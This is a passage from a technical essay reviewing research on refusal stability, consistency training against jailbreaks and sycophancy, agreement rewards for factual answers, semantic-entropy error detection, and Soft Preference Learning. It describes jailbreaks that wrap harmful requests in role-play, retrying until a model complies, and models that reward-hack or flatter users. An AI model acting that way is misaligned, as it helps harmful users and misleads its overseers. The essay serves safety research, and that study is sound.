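Some of the instability came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1 and sometimes gave different labels to identical text. This happened on 9 of the 154 requests where Qwen 2.5's answers were identical, and on 1 of the 643 where Llama's were. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the answers from two of the models and agreed with Haiku on 89.1% of them. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The lower figure is also imperfect, because dropping disputed answers removes some that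 really were borderline.

The index also doesn't measure whether the answers are right. A model that complies 20 times out of 20 gets a perfect score. A request with 17 refusals and 3 compliances scores 0.85 and counts as stable, yet someone who asks five times has a 56% chance of getting help at least once. In the table, Gemma was the most stable model and refused least often, while Qwen 3 refused most often and tied for least stable. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a more stable model can refuse less often than a less stable one.

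The models are vulnerable to repeated attempts. At least one answer complied in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. Larsen calculated that a user would need about two tries to get a compliant answer in the median case among those 454.

### Where the rule is unclear

Most of the instability came from requests where the right response isn't obvious. The 112 requests for copyrighted text had a mean index of 0.568, and 89.3% of them were unstable. Hacking requests had a mean index of 0.862, and 22% were unstable. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. The models complied with copyright requests 45.9% of the time, and Larsen suggests they were uncertain whether reproducing such text counts as harm.

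These categories are rough because Larsen assigned them afterwards by searching the requests for keywords, and 292 requests matched none. The reported shares for copyright, hacking and misinformation imply about 132 unstable requests, but the highest total reported for any one model is about 125. Either some requests fell into several categories or the figures come from different sets of labels. The gap between copyright and the other categories is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

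Making the model more consistent won't clarify an unclear rule. A developer first has to decide, for example, whether the model should quote a song lyric, summarise it or decline. Another option is to make the model cautious where raters disagree. Reducing entropy without deciding what the model should do would make policy out of whichever response happened to be most common.

The temperature setting with the most consistent decisions did not produce the fewest harmful answers. Compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1, where decisions were least stable. Larsen thinks the models may have produced less coherent answers that failed to help, so this result is not a reason to use a high temperature.

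All four models had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Larsen also compared only finished models, so the results can't show whether preference tuning made their refusals more or less stable.

### When lower entropy is worse

A calculation with two outcomes makes the problem plain. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request with probability $p$ and otherwise refuses. The entropy of its decision, in bits, is

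$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Chance of compliance | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |
| 0% | 0 |

Lower entropy in a model's choice to comply or refuse doesn't show that the model has become safer, because $H(p) = H(1-p)$. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request in 60% of samples. Raising that rate to 90% or lowering it to 10% would cut the entropy roughly in half, but the first change makes the model worse and the second makes it much better.

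Training that only minimises entropy would push the model in the wrong direction here, towards always complying. The slope of the curve is $\log_2((1-p)/p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is above one half, so from 60% the quickest way to reduce entropy is to comply more. On a request that the model already refuses most of the time, the same training would help.

The reward determines whether tuning pushes the model toward refusing or complying. At 60% compliance, the odds of complying are 1.5 to 1. If refusing earns 0.5 more reward than complying and $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula for the ideal tuned model multiplies those odds by $e^{-5}$. Compliance falls to about 1%, which lowers the entropy to 0.08 bits. As with the nerve-agent request, even 1% is too much if someone can keep asking.

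Rewarding agreement between answers has the same weakness as minimising entropy. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models on relations between answers as well as on each answer separately. Their basic reward is 0 if two answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't, so a model that refuses everything gets the best possible score. They recognise the danger of overly conservative behavior and propose combining the consistency score with rewards for being helpful and specific. Rewards for consistent factual answers need a similar safeguard.

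### Training a model to ignore the wrapping

The best-known safety method of this kind deals with refusals that change when the prompt changes, and doesn't try to make repeated samples of the same prompt agree. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in other text, such as a role-play, to get past a model's refusals. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In both cases, a model may respond well to the plain prompt and badly once someone adds irrelevant text.

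Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a Google DeepMind paper, use the good response to correct the bad one. They give the model a plain harmful request and save its refusal. They then train it to produce that same refusal when it sees the wrapped request:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(y_{\text{plain}} \mid x_{\text{wrapped}})$$

This is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced earlier to reduce sycophancy. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but complied with the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. With this filter, the model is trained to refuse in both cases. The researchers warn that without it, the method could just as well train a model to be consistently unsafe.

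They also tested activation consistency training, or ACT. It leaves the answers alone and instead brings the numbers inside the model, as it reads the wrapped prompt, close to those it computes for the plain one. For comparison, they ran DPO with the refusal as the preferred answer and the compliant answer as the rejected one. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were as follows, with separate training runs for jailbreaks and sycophancy:

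| Measure | Before | BCT | ACT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% | 3.5% |
| Successful jailbreaks, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% | 8.1% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% | 83.7% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% | 63.8% |
| Sycophancy avoided | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |
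| Exam questions right (MMLU) | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% | 89.6% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm jailbreaks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. The tests used only 191 harmless requests, written to look dangerous, so ordinary users would probably notice less of a change. The effect on harmless requests also varied by model. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT cut successful ClearHarm jailbreaks from 76.4% to 11.0%, left the XSTest score at 93.0% and lowered the WildJailbreak score from 97.1% to 89.4%. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the excess refusals, but they didn't test this.

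A later method trains on the model's own current answers instead of saved ones. In Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, the model answers the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain prompt scores each token. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_{\text{wrapped}})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x_{\text{plain}})\big)$$

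where $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy. In theory, this should be gentler on variety than BCT with a single saved answer, because the divergence reaches zero when the model gives the wrapped prompt the same range of answers that its original version gave the plain one.

Han and colleagues' method cut the average rate at which three models adopted a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT cut it to 11.2%. They also trained an attacking model against each defended model. It succeeded on about 12% of held-out requests against Qwen3-4B with BCT and on none with the new method. The paper gives the attacker's average success rate against BCT across models as about 5% in the results but 13% in the abstract. The two methods differed more in their side effects. After BCT on jailbreaks, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on tests of science, maths and instruction following, while the new method preserved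 much of its ability.

### What else the training changes

Models have settled on the wrong answer in practice. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models to misbehave in four ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. ACT raised it by an average of 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0, though the BCT runs varied too much to establish a direction. These models were already sycophantic on plain prompts, so the answers used as targets were often sycophantic too. Irpan and colleagues got a different result because they started from models that usually behaved well on plain prompts.

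Consistency training did reduce other faults. Reward hacking, in which a model games its tests instead of doing the task, fell by 48.5 points with BCT and 55.2 with ACT. Africa and Mani suggest that agreement suppresses erratic misbehavior and reinforces steady misbehavior. But training models on their own most probable answers, with no step to select for consistency, also reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs. And on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The score is still low, but the increase is a clear reason to test refusals again after any such training.

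The effects of training can also spread from one kind of prompt to another. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) used BCT to stop Gemma 3 27B from giving distressed answers after users repeatedly rejected its work. Its answers became calmer, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. The researchers think the model had learned to stay engaged under pressure, even when it should have refused a dangerous request. Its scores on general tests barely changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

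Consistency training can also remove useful variation. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave two small models multiple-choice questions with hints such as "I believe the answer is B". They trained the models with four consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. On questions that the models got wrong without a hint, correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This happens because a model can fully satisfy the training objective by ignoring every hint.

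Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by making BCT's targets depend on whether the hint was right, but this mostly weakened the training against wrong hints as well. They point to a more promising approach by Wang and colleagues (2026), who used hints that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers instead of agreement. Those models still did well when the hint was right.

None of these studies on consistency training compared the range of stories or ideas a model could produce before and after. They tested exam knowledge, maths, instruction following, refusals and the quality of conversation. Irpan and colleagues came closest, noting that models trained with ACT explained their refusals more and sometimes stayed in character while declining. They speculated that BCT may lower the entropy of answers because it trains on specific wording, but they didn't measure this, and their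 remark concerns only refusals.

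## Training models to answer factual questions the same way each time

The consistency methods for refusals mostly copy a response that the model already gets right to other prompts. On factual questions, often nobody has checked which response is right. An alternative is to sample many answers and reward the model when they agree with one another.

### Rewarding agreement between paraphrases

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, gives the example of two customers who might ask a bank's assistant how to close a savings account, in slightly different words, and be told to do different things. The paper studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents for each question and the model uses them to answer. Rewording a question can change which documents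 are fetched, and it can change the model's answer even when the documents are the same. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Llama-3.1-8B's answers to paraphrases agreed 77.8% of the time, as judged by a larger model. When every paraphrase came with the same documents, agreement rose to 88.5%, so about half of the disagreement came from the model itself.

Their method, Paraphrased Set GRPO (PS-GRPO), takes six paraphrases of a question and samples four answers to each. It then rewards each answer for resembling the answers to the other paraphrases:

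$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u \neq i}\sum_{m=1}^{g}\mathrm{sim}(o_{ij},\,o_{um})$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the $j$-th answer to paraphrase $i$, $n$ is the number of paraphrases, and $g$ is the number of answers to each. The similarity measure is BLEU, which counts shared words and, for long answers, shared word pairs. An answer scores 0.75 if it is identical to 15 of the 20 answers to the other paraphrases and shares no words with the other five. Scoring all 24 answers this way takes 480 comparisons. To reduce computation, the researchers compared each answer with just one answer to each of three randomly chosen paraphrases, which takes 72 comparisons.

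GRPO then compares each reward with the average for the four answers to the same paraphrase. As the formula is printed, training can favour answers that agree with the rest only when some answers to the same paraphrase differ. If one paraphrase of the Berlin Wall question always gets 1989 and another always gets 1990, the four answers to each paraphrase earn equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them.

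Where the right answer $y^\star$ is known, the researchers add a second reward for accuracy:

$$r^{\text{final}}_{ij} = \alpha\, r_{ij} + \gamma\, \mathrm{Acc}(o_{ij},\,y^\star)$$

They gave the two parts equal weight and measured accuracy by word overlap with the known answer. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, before and after training, with each paraphrase fetching its own documents:

| Question set | Answers that agree | Exactly the right answer | Right answer appears somewhere |
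|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% → 91.3% | 56% → 77% | 74% → 83% |
| HotpotQA | 62.5% → 73.6% | 37% → 45% | 42% → 48% |
| 2Wiki | 65.5% → 77.8% | 28% → 39% | 37% → 40% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2% → 72.3% | 8% → 23% | 12% → 25% |

Agreement and accuracy both improved on every set. But on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the trained model's answers agreed 72% of the time and were right only about a quarter of the time. Even if its answers agreed perfectly on every question it got right, they must have agreed roughly 63% of the time on the others, so much of the new consistency was in wrong answers.

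To find out what the agreement reward does by itself, the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on TriviaQA with each reward separately:

| Reward | Answers that agree | Exactly the right answer | Right answer appears somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.0% | 42.0% | 58.0% |
| Agreement only | 79.0% | 51.5% | 59.0% |
| Accuracy only | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Both | 81.8% | 60.0% | 68.0% |

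The researchers take the rise from 42.0% to 51.5% as a sign that agreement alone improves accuracy. This is doubtful, because the share of responses containing the correct answer barely changed (last column). The model may mostly have learned to give its answers in a shorter, more standard form. The two rewards together did much better than either alone.

Here, too, training on agreement alone relied indirectly on correct answers. The model that paraphrased the questions saw the correct answers because, without them, it changed the questions' meaning, for example by turning a question about a person's nationality into one about ethnic background. Rewarding a model for giving the same answer to both would train it to make errors.

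For questions that need long answers, the researchers used only the agreement reward, with a small KL penalty to keep the model from settling on generic answers. On ELI5, a set of requests for plain explanations, agreement rose from 62.8% to 72.7% and judged accuracy from 74% to 78%. On Natural Questions, agreement rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. Most of the accuracy scores are whole percentages, which suggests tests of about 100 questions, too few for such small changes in accuracy to mean much.

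BLEU rewards identical wording, which is unnecessary. Replacing it with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, lowered the overlap in wording on Natural Questions from 22.8 to 18.5 and left judged agreement at about 60%. A reward can therefore make answers agree in content without making their wording as uniform as BLEU does, though using BERTScore took 37% more GPU power. The researchers warn that rewarding agreement on open-ended questions may suppress valid alternative perspectives.

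### An entropy measure that misses meaning

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, apply GRPO to career and investment advice. They want a man and a woman who ask the same question to get the same information. Their reward combines "helpfulness" and consistency:

$$R = \alpha H_{\text{norm}} + \beta F_{\text{norm}}, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

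$H_{\text{norm}}$ is the entropy of the symbols in the text of one answer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It is high when many different symbols appear about equally often. $F_{\text{norm}}$ is high when the answers to the male and female versions have similar entropies. (The $\beta$ here is a weight, not the strength of a KL penalty.)

This entropy depends on the symbols in a text, regardless of what the text means. "Buy shares, not bonds" and "Buy bonds, not shares" contain the same symbols, so they have the same entropy and would get a perfect consistency score. The helpfulness term has a similar flaw, because a random string of characters would score higher than any sensible advice. A KL penalty discourages the model from producing such strings, but it doesn't make the term a better measure of useful information.

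After training a one-billion-parameter Llama model, Prabhune and colleagues found that the average entropy gap between the male and female versions fell from 0.06 to 0.00 for job questions and from 0.21 to 0.03 for investment questions. Neither gap was statistically significant before training. Of the 51 questions they list, three had a significant gap before training and two had one afterwards, which is about what chance would produce. They acknowledge that entropy may not capture what users value in consistency. Having a judge compare the content of the paired answers would have been a much better test.

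### Rewarding the most common meaning

Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO) compares the meanings of answers and needs no answer key. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, sample a group of $G$ answers to a question, sort them into clusters with the same meaning, and reward each answer by the size of its cluster:

$$r_i = \frac{|c(o_i)|}{G}$$

If seven of ten sampled answers share a meaning, each of those seven receives a reward of 0.7. GRPO then makes the common meanings more probable, which lowers semantic entropy. For maths, simple software can check whether two final answers match. For other subjects, a small language model makes the comparison, and training often ended in reward hacking when that model was weaker.

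EMPO skips questions whose semantic entropy is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. When entropy is very high, no answer is clearly the most common, so the largest cluster is an unreliable training signal. When it is very low, the answers already agree, and more training would mainly make the model overconfident and reduce diversity further.

*Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues against suppressing high-entropy questions, because varied answers often give the model the most to learn from. The objection is strong when something outside the model can score the answers. If one of eight different answers is right and a checker can identify it, the question is very useful for training. EMPO has no checker, so the same eight answers give it no training signal.

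EMPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths tests from 30.7% to 48.1%, slightly above the 46.8% that GRPO reached with an answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, it raised another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 32.1% to 50.1%. But without training, that model reached 46.8% when shown five worked examples, so much of the gain probably came from learning how to present an answer. The base models also caught up with the trained ones when each had many attempts at a problem. Zhang, Wu and colleagues conclude that EMPO mostly helps a model select reasoning it could already produce.

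### Knowing and guessing

Whether rewarding agreement makes a model more accurate depends on how it answers before training. Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times and answers Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. EMPO gives these answers rewards of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which GRPO turns into advantages of about +0.65, −1.38 and −1.79. Training then makes Canberra more likely, even though the correct answer was never supplied. This works because the model already gets the capital right most of the time. The Olmo 3 base model was in a similar position on school maths, where taking a majority vote over its answers greatly improved its score.

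*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example of a model that is guessing. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question five times with D, A, B, D and C, when the right answer was B. The semantic entropy was 1.92 bits, the highest possible for five answers to a four-option question. EMPO would give the two Ds an advantage of +1.22 and the other answers −0.82, making the right answer less probable only because D happened to come up twice. The upper threshold is meant to exclude such questions.

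No entropy threshold can detect that a model favors a misconception. If the first model had answered Sydney seven times and Canberra twice, its semantic entropy would still be 1.16 bits and its rewards would be the same, but training would now reinforce the wrong answer, that Sydney is the capital.

Taking a majority vote over more samples doesn't help when the model is usually wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers questions with two possible answers and a model that gives the right one with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$. The chance that a majority of $m$ samples is wrong is then at most $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. At 70% accuracy and 50 samples, that is under 2%. At 30% accuracy, the same bound limits the chance that the majority is right, so the majority is wrong more than 98% of the time.

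GRPO can make a wrong majority answer harder to correct. *JURY-RL* (2026) analyses majority-vote rewards, which give 1 to answers that match the most common one and 0 to the rest. As the majority grows, the advantage of each majority answer shrinks towards zero, and the penalty for any other answer grows without limit. If nine of ten answers are wrong in the same way, each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.33 and the one right answer gets −3.

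He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested several rewards that models derive from their own outputs. With all of them, accuracy rose at first and later fell, and when it fell depended more on the starting model than on the settings. Training on small datasets avoided this collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) points out that the fall in accuracy is easy to miss because the model's self-assigned reward keeps rising. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem.

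*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) offers good evidence on the other side. It found that majority-vote rewards change a model in nearly the same direction as rewards based on true answers. Wrong votes on different problems push the model in unrelated directions, so they largely cancel out across a batch. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true labels left the direction intact, but reversing the same share by a common rule destroyed it. Training on true answers still gave somewhat better results.

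Errors are probably less likely to cancel out on factual questions than on reasoning problems. Errors on hundreds of algebra problems can cancel out because the problems draw on shared skills, but a model that learns the wrong capital of Australia may not be corrected by learning the capital of Peru. Popular misconceptions might also resemble one another enough to act like Wilson's common rule.

A better consistency test can rule out some ways of being consistent without being correct. In *The Art of Interrogation*, Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether one object in a picture is to the left of another, then flip the picture, which should reverse the answer, so a model that always says "true" fails. They also pair the answers to the two versions in the way that exposes the most inconsistency. Under random pairing, a model that guesses earns an average reward of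 0.5. With 16 answers to each version, their pairing cuts that to about 0.14. Training on this reward alone nearly matched training on correct answers across four kinds of spatial question. However, a model that always confuses left and right would still score perfectly, and most facts have no equivalent of flipping the picture.

### Consistent errors and a weaker warning

A 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar and colleagues made semantic entropy well known as a way to detect fabrication. A model that invents an answer will often invent a different one next time. Asked for the capital of Canada, it might say Toronto, then Montreal, then Vancouver. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the method catches one subset of false answers, called confabulations, and works on kinds of questions it was not developed on.

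Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, can't catch an error that the model repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 samples all have the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher warning score than a random right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since self-consistent errors have little or no entropy. More worryingly, varied errors became much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

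A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a detector that uses the second model's internal activity improved detection in every comparison.

Common misconceptions are particularly hard to detect. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, where wrong answers often repeat misconceptions that models learned from people. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) argue that detection methods detect consistency rather than correctness.

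Inconsistent answers can warn a user or a monitoring system that something is wrong, and training for agreement can remove that warning from the errors it fails to correct. This qualifies the PS-GRPO paper's argument that being consistently wrong is better than being inconsistently wrong because the outputs are at least predictable. Neither the PS-GRPO nor the EMPO experiments measured how well semantic entropy detected errors before and after training, which would be an easy and useful test.

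Ordinary post-training offers indirect evidence. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and counted how often all ten fell into one cluster. This happened on 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% with the tuned version. On such questions, semantic entropy is zero, so it can't flag a wrong answer. In a separate series of models, the share rose from 0% to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 4.0% after DPO. Liu attributes the effect to DPO, but that increase is far too small to explain the Qwen result, and another series that included DPO reached only 0.5%. The main counts also cluster answers by shared word pairs, which is a crude measure of whether they mean the same thing. Post-training can clearly make semantic entropy less useful for detecting errors, but how much depends on the model and the training.

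Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, instead train models to vary their wording. They found that Llama-3-8B gave identical text all ten times for about 12% of its false answers on one question set. They then fine-tuned models on several wordings of each right answer, and used DPO to favour varied wordings over repetitive ones. On TriviaQA, the varied supervised fine-tuning raised Llama's AUROC for hallucination detection from 0.778 to 0.807, and the DPO version reached 0.816, while ordinary fine-tuning gave 0.775. The advantage was less consistent elsewhere, and ordinary fine-tuning sometimes outperformed the varied supervised version.

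Their explanation is that a model that has practiced rewording changes only the words when it knows the answer, but tends to change the meaning too when it doesn't, which reveals that it is guessing. If that holds up, varied wording is worth keeping on factual questions even though readers don't need it.

### "I don't know" as a consistent answer

Some questions have answers that a model never learned. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that none of three popular models gave the correct title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. The paper argues that the usual training objectives would produce errors even with error-free training data. When a model hasn't learned the answer, the best consistent response is "I don't know".

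The agreement rewards above don't specifically encourage a model to answer "I don't know." Under PS-GRPO with the accuracy term, an answer that matches all the others gets 1 for agreement and up to 1 more for being correct. Always answering "I don't know" therefore gets 1, the same as always giving one wrong answer. EMPO treats "I don't know" as another cluster. If it replaced one of the answers that appear only once in the D, A, B, D, C example, it would get the same −0.82. If it became the most common response, the model could learn to give it even to questions it can usually answer.

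With an answer key, a scoring rule can separate these cases. Give 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −$c$ for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p - c(1-p)$ from answering, so it should answer only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With an error penalty of $c = 1$, the model that says Canberra 70% of the time has an expected score of 0.4 if it answers, so it should answer. A model guessing among four options has an expected score of −0.5, so it should abstain. Both can then become perfectly consistent, the first by always answering Canberra and the second by always saying it doesn't know. With no penalty for errors, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Raising $c$ to 3 raises the threshold for answering to a 75% chance of being correct, and the first model should then abstain too. The penalty therefore has to reflect how harmful an error is.

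The rule only works if some signal in the model distinguishes questions it can answer from questions it can't. Liu's tests of token entropy as that signal had mixed results. On school maths problems, answering only the half for which token entropy indicated the least uncertainty raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. On TruthfulQA, token entropy was barely better than chance at detecting errors, with an AUROC of 0.52. These tests filtered the answers of a finished model, so they don't establish that rewarding abstention during training would work, but they suggest it would be easier for maths problems than for questions about popular misconceptions.

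Instead of abstaining, a system can pass the question to another model. In the D, A, B, D, C example, the high semantic entropy led the system to hand the question to a model six times larger, which correctly answered B. If the small model had first been trained to say D every time, its semantic entropy would have been zero and the system would not have handed the question over.

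## Soft Preference Learning and a separate setting for entropy

Developers use agreement rewards to narrow a model's answers. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), a method from Slocum and colleagues, instead lets them ask for more variety during preference tuning than the usual KL penalty allows. The argument for SPL begins with a calculation of how a modest majority among raters becomes near-unanimity in a tuned model.

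### How a majority takes over

Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model learns this perfectly. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the reward gap is then $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting that gap into the formula for the ideal tuned model gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

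Tuning therefore raises the raters' odds to the power $1/\beta$. If 60% of them prefer A, the odds are 1.5 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives both answers the same probability, the tuned odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98% of the time. Here is how often it gives A with other majorities and other values of $\beta$:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
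|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The distortion occurs even when training works as intended. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) stress that it remains even when the reward model represents human preferences exactly. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where minority preferences almost vanish.

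Whether this is bad depends on why the raters disagree. If 60% of them like one story and 40% like another, the model has dropped a story that many people wanted. But when 60% know the capital of Australia and the rest guess, dropping the minority's answers only removes guesses.

A large $\beta$ mostly preserves the reference model's probabilities, which are rarely equal across answers, so setting $\beta$ to 1 is not the easy fix it appears to be from the table. Suppose the reference model gives A with a probability of 10%, while 60% of raters prefer A. At $\beta = 1$, the tuned model gives A 14% of the time.

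### Splitting the penalty in two

The KL penalty combines two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the tuned model's answers. $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over those answers, which is high when the tuned model often gives answers that were improbable under the reference model. The usual penalty thus rewards variety and closeness to the reference model with the same weight. SPL gives each its own:

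$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ brings back the standard objective. To solve the general case, write the objective for one prompt as a sum over answers:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) - \alpha \log \pi(y)\big]$$

The first two terms in the brackets equal $\alpha \log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}\big)$. The proof for the standard objective then carries over, and the ideal model, with $Z(x)$ again making the probabilities add up to 1, is

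$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Now $\alpha$ alone controls how strongly reward differences count, and the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ controls how much of the reference model's leaning survives. This is how often the tuned model gives A when 60% of raters prefer it:

| Setting | Indifferent reference model | Reference model gives A 10% |
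|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
| Standard, β = 1 | 60% | 14% |
| SPL, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 60% | 55% |

With $\alpha = 1$ and a uniform reference model, the model matches the raters exactly. Xiao and colleagues get an exact match with any reference model by dropping the cross-entropy term, which amounts to setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

The reference model also keeps the text readable, so weakening it makes nonsense more likely. Suppose the reference model gives a nonsense string a millionth of the probability of a good answer. Raised to the power 0.1, that ratio becomes about a quarter, and only the reward is left to suppress the nonsense. Xiao and colleagues ended up using a variant of their method restricted to responses that resemble natural language. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha$ between $\beta$ and 1, and they suggest that noise in the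 ratings is one reason. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in one of their datasets, probably often by mistake, and a model that matches raters exactly reproduces their mistakes.

In practice, they trained with a modified DPO loss, which needs only pairs of preferred and rejected answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

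### A temperature for whole answers

You can also get the ideal SPL model by raising each answer's probability under the ideal DPO model to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaling. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ therefore acts like a temperature applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. Slocum and colleagues call it the global temperature.

The difference between ordinary and global temperature matters for stories. Suppose a model begins half its stories with "Dr. Amelia", always followed by the same plot, and the other half with "A surgeon", followed by any of 100 equally likely plots. An ordinary temperature of 2 leaves each opening at 50% because they are already equally likely. A global temperature of 2 cuts the Dr. Amelia story to 9% because it evens out the probabilities of whole stories, and each of the other 100 starts out much less likely. Global temperature also keeps whole answers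 in the same order of probability, which ordinary temperature doesn't guarantee.

This doesn't explain why SPL's text should stay readable, since an opening that leads into nonsense also has a huge number of continuations. A more likely explanation is that the training pairs consist of ordinary answers, so the loss mostly evens out the probabilities of readable text and never directly encourages gibberish.

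### Results on chat, maths and calibration

For the chat tests, Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 new prompts and compared SPL at global temperatures from 1 to 11 with DPO at ordinary temperatures from 1 to 1.5. They paired three measures of variety with three of quality, and SPL gave a better tradeoff than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine pairings. It beat top-p, top-k and min-p sampling in six of the nine. (Min-p excludes tokens whose probability is too small a fraction of the top token's.) Quality still fell as the global temperature rose, but the answers never became mostly nonsense.

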